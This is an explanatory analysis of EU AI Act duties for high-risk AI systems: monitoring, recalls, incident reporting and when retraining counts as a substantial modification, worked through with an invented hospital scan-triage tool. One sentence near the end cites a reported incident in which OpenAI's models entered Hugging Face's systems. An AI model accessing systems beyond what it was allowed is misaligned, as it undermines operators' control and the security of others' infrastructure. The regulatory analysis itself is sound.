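Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the July amendments marked. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers. The provider must be able to use this data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy.

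If a provider has reason to think that its system doesn't conform to the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and to inform its deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall takes systems that deployers already have out of use. The US term "recall" is broader and can include installing corrected software. "Corrective action" in Article 20 is also broader than the term quality managers use, because it includes disabling a system, which stops the harm without removing its cause. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause with the deployer that reported the problem and inform the authorities.

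Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death. The provider must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause until it has told the authorities. An update before then could destroy the version that investigators need for a replay test.

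Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and pass on relevant information. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider and the national authority, and suspend use. It must report a serious incident to the provider immediately.

This division suits what each side can see and do. Unlike the US rules that González and colleagues criticised, the Act makes both sides responsible for noticing a decline. But it gives no figure for how far performance must fall before either has to act.

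### Which changes need a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. For some systems, an independent organisation called a notified body takes part. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change, even if only the current deployer will use the modified system.

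The definition does not distinguish between the model and the workflow. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists changes that could affect compliance, including retraining, new system prompts, different safety thresholds and changes to human oversight. In one of its examples, a company uses a settings screen supplied by the vendor to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

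Article 43(4) also exempts changes that the provider planned in advance for systems that continue to learn after sale. Recital 128, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so the exemption may not cover manual recalibration by an engineer. This should rarely matter, because a change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification under Article 3(23).

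Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. The same happens if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by using a general chatbot to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Since the July amendments, that help explicitly includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing. CERRE points out that the Act doesn't seem to require the deployer to tell the original provider about the modification, so the original provider may not know it has to help.

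### A tool that misses bleeds in older patients

The invented hospital's tool puts head scans that score 60 or more at the top of the reading list. This example assumes that all the duties now apply. The documentation gives a sensitivity of 90% and no separate figure for older patients. In one quarter, the tool missed 18 of the 60 patients over 80 who had bleeds. At that rate the hospital would have expected six misses, and 18 is far too many to be chance. Among the 140 younger patients with bleeds, the tool missed 14, as expected.

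The hospital must tell the maker. It probably also has to tell the authority and suspend the tool, because staff were following the instructions and a missed bleed can kill. But suspension could lengthen the average wait, which AI ranking can shorten, as it did in the Hamburg simulation. The hospital might prefer to keep using the tool and ignore its scores only for patients over 80. Article 26 refers to suspending use of the system and doesn't mention partial suspension, so the hospital should ask the authority before relying on that option.

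Suppose the hospital changes its own procedure so that a radiologist reads every scan of a patient over 80 within 30 minutes, whatever the score. This adds a human check without changing the system, so it should not need a new assessment. The maker still has its duties, because other hospitals may have the same problem and no such rule.

The hospital could instead lower the threshold to 40 for patients over 80. If the maker's assessment and instructions allow for this, the change was planned. If the hospital makes the change with its own software, it may have made a substantial modification and become the provider. It could then have to carry out a conformity assessment that it has no staff for, even though the repair was quick and possibly effective.

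In the second case, the maker recalibrates the model. It treats scores as percentages and multiplies the predicted odds for patients over 80 by 1.85, which raises a score of 45 to 60. If ten of the 18 missed bleeds had scored at least 45, the tool would now catch 52 of the 60, or 87%. False alarms in this age group rise from 8% to 12%, which is within the 15% limit in the original assessment's plan, so the maker can release the update without a new assessment. It must still tell hospitals about the fault, update its documentation and monitor the result. If false alarms had risen to 18%, the change would have gone beyond the plan, and the maker would have had to decide whether the change affected compliance.

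A planned recalibration of one AI system can still make another perform worse. CERRE imagines a hospital where one tool estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second tool on the ward uses that estimate to set its alarm. The first tool's maker carries out a planned recalibration to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward tool may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because its maker tested it with the old estimates. Article 72 requires providers to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but the hospital may be the only organisation that knows which tools it has connected.

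In the third case, the maker retrains the model on more scans of older patients and also teaches it to detect strokes caused by blocked arteries. Unless the original assessment covered this new purpose, the change is a substantial modification, and the new version needs its own assessment before release. According to CERRE, the EU's general guide to product rules allows makers to reuse tests of anything the change doesn't affect. Article 20 still requires immediate action on the old version, so the maker can't leave hospitals with the faulty tool while it waits for approval of the new one. It may have to release a recalibration first or disable the tool for older patients.

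Unplanned retraining that only improves detection of bleeds is harder to classify. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. On that reading, even a pure improvement could need a new assessment. Under the general guide, as CERRE summarises it, the test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the risk. That is a better test for a repair, provided the maker checks the risk for each group of patients separately.

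Sometimes a supplier makes the change, rather than the hospital or the maker. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* gives the example of a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms using another company's language model. That company retrains its model, and the chatbot starts to rank patients differently. The paper treats this as a substantial modification. It recommends going back to the last validated version, testing the new one on each group of patients and reassessing it. It also recommends a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of such changes. The contract should also keep the old version available so that it can be restored.

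### Where medical device law overlaps

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to monitor their devices, correct faults and report serious incidents. The AI Act adds to these duties but is designed to avoid duplicating them. The maker's conformity assessment follows the medical device procedure and will also cover the AI Act's requirements. For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, so the maker would report a patient's death from a missed bleed under medical device law.

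The overlap may shrink further. The July amendments allow the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to limit some of the Act's duties, including those in Articles 20 and 25, where product law gives equal protection. The Commission must specify the details by August 2027.

According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, medical device law has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". A medical AI manufacturer may therefore have to judge the same retraining by two tests that give different answers.

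Whether a tool counts as a medical device can also be uncertain. The maker of a reading-list tool might call it workflow software, since a radiologist still reads every scan. The paper argues that regulators should consider how the tool foreseeably affects decisions about individual patients, whatever its maker calls it. This seems right, given the nine-hour wait at the invented hospital.

### What applies in December 2026

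The amendments postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 20, 25 and 26. They left the dates for Articles 43, 72 and 73 alone, which produces an odd result:

| Provision | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Definition of substantial modification (Article 3(23)) | 2 February 2025 |
| New assessments, monitoring and incident reports (Articles 43, 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification as high-risk, and Articles 20, 25 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
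| The same provisions, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 43, 72 and 73 are formally in force, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are not yet in force, so the duties in these articles probably don't bind anyone yet. A hospital that found the fault today would have to rely on medical device law and its contract with the maker.

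Some tools fall into both groups. Software that sorts patients as they arrive at an emergency department can be a medical device, and emergency patient triage is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The amendments specify which assessment procedure such a tool must follow but not which date applies, so a cautious maker would prepare for December 2027.

Much of the guidance is also still in draft or not yet published. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by August 2025, and the Commission published a draft that September. The draft treats harm as an indirect result of an AI system if, for example, a doctor relies on the system's wrong analysis of a scan. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that draft guidance on which systems are high-risk followed on 19 May 2026. Guidance on monitoring plans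 is due by September 2027.

A separate duty to report serious incidents already applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report of the incident in which OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, but may not require one for future incidents.

### Whether reassessment discourages repair

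Reassessment may discourage repairs, as González and colleagues argued about new applications in the US. In *Who moved my scan?*, Raz, Inbar and Avnoon (2025) write that the cost and paperwork of reassessment almost always lead makers to avoid retraining medical AI after release. Hospitals then use the tools selectively. Their example is ChestLink, which in 2022 became the first fully autonomous medical AI approved for sale in the EU. It may report on a chest X-ray by itself only if the patient is healthy. Raz and colleagues argue that letting it learn from all X-rays under doctors' supervision could have shown whether the restriction costs more than it saves.

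This is thin evidence about the AI Act, because Raz and colleagues do not count the repairs that makers abandoned, and their own fieldwork is in hospitals that follow US rules. CERRE also warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification would discourage improvements. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrower definition, supported or gave input to its project, although CERRE says they are not responsible for its conclusions.

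The Act's treatment of older systems gives the critics a stronger argument. A maker that lawfully sells one copy of a medical tool before August 2028 can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Retraining the head-scan tool to fix its errors in older patients could count as such a change, and the maker would then have to meet all the requirements. It would therefore have a reason to choose a smaller repair, such as a warning in the instructions. Medical device law limits this incentive because it still requires makers to correct faults. Systems intended for public authorities must also comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

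A repair nobody has reviewed can do new harm. Raz and colleagues acknowledge that learning after release may introduce new biases. Suppose the maker of the head-scan tool retrains it, and misses among patients over 80 fall from 18 to 7 a quarter, while misses among younger patients rise from 14 to 23. The total falls from 32 to 30, so the update looks like a small improvement. A maker eager to fix the reported fault might not look for the rise among younger patients, and a reviewer would catch it only by asking for results by age.

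Planning repairs in advance would address much of the criticism. In its first assessment, the maker could state that it will retrain the model if sensitivity in any age group falls below a set level, and that no other group may lose more than 2 percentage points. It could then quickly release any repair that met those limits, which the repair described above would not. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed such a plan must be, and CERRE adds that providers can choose how broadly to define what the first assessment covers. A vague plan could exempt almost any change from a new assessment, so assessors should insist on numerical limits for each group.

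Bio-creep can occur even under strict limits. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor changes adds up to a substantial modification, though it recognises that these checks would add to providers' costs.
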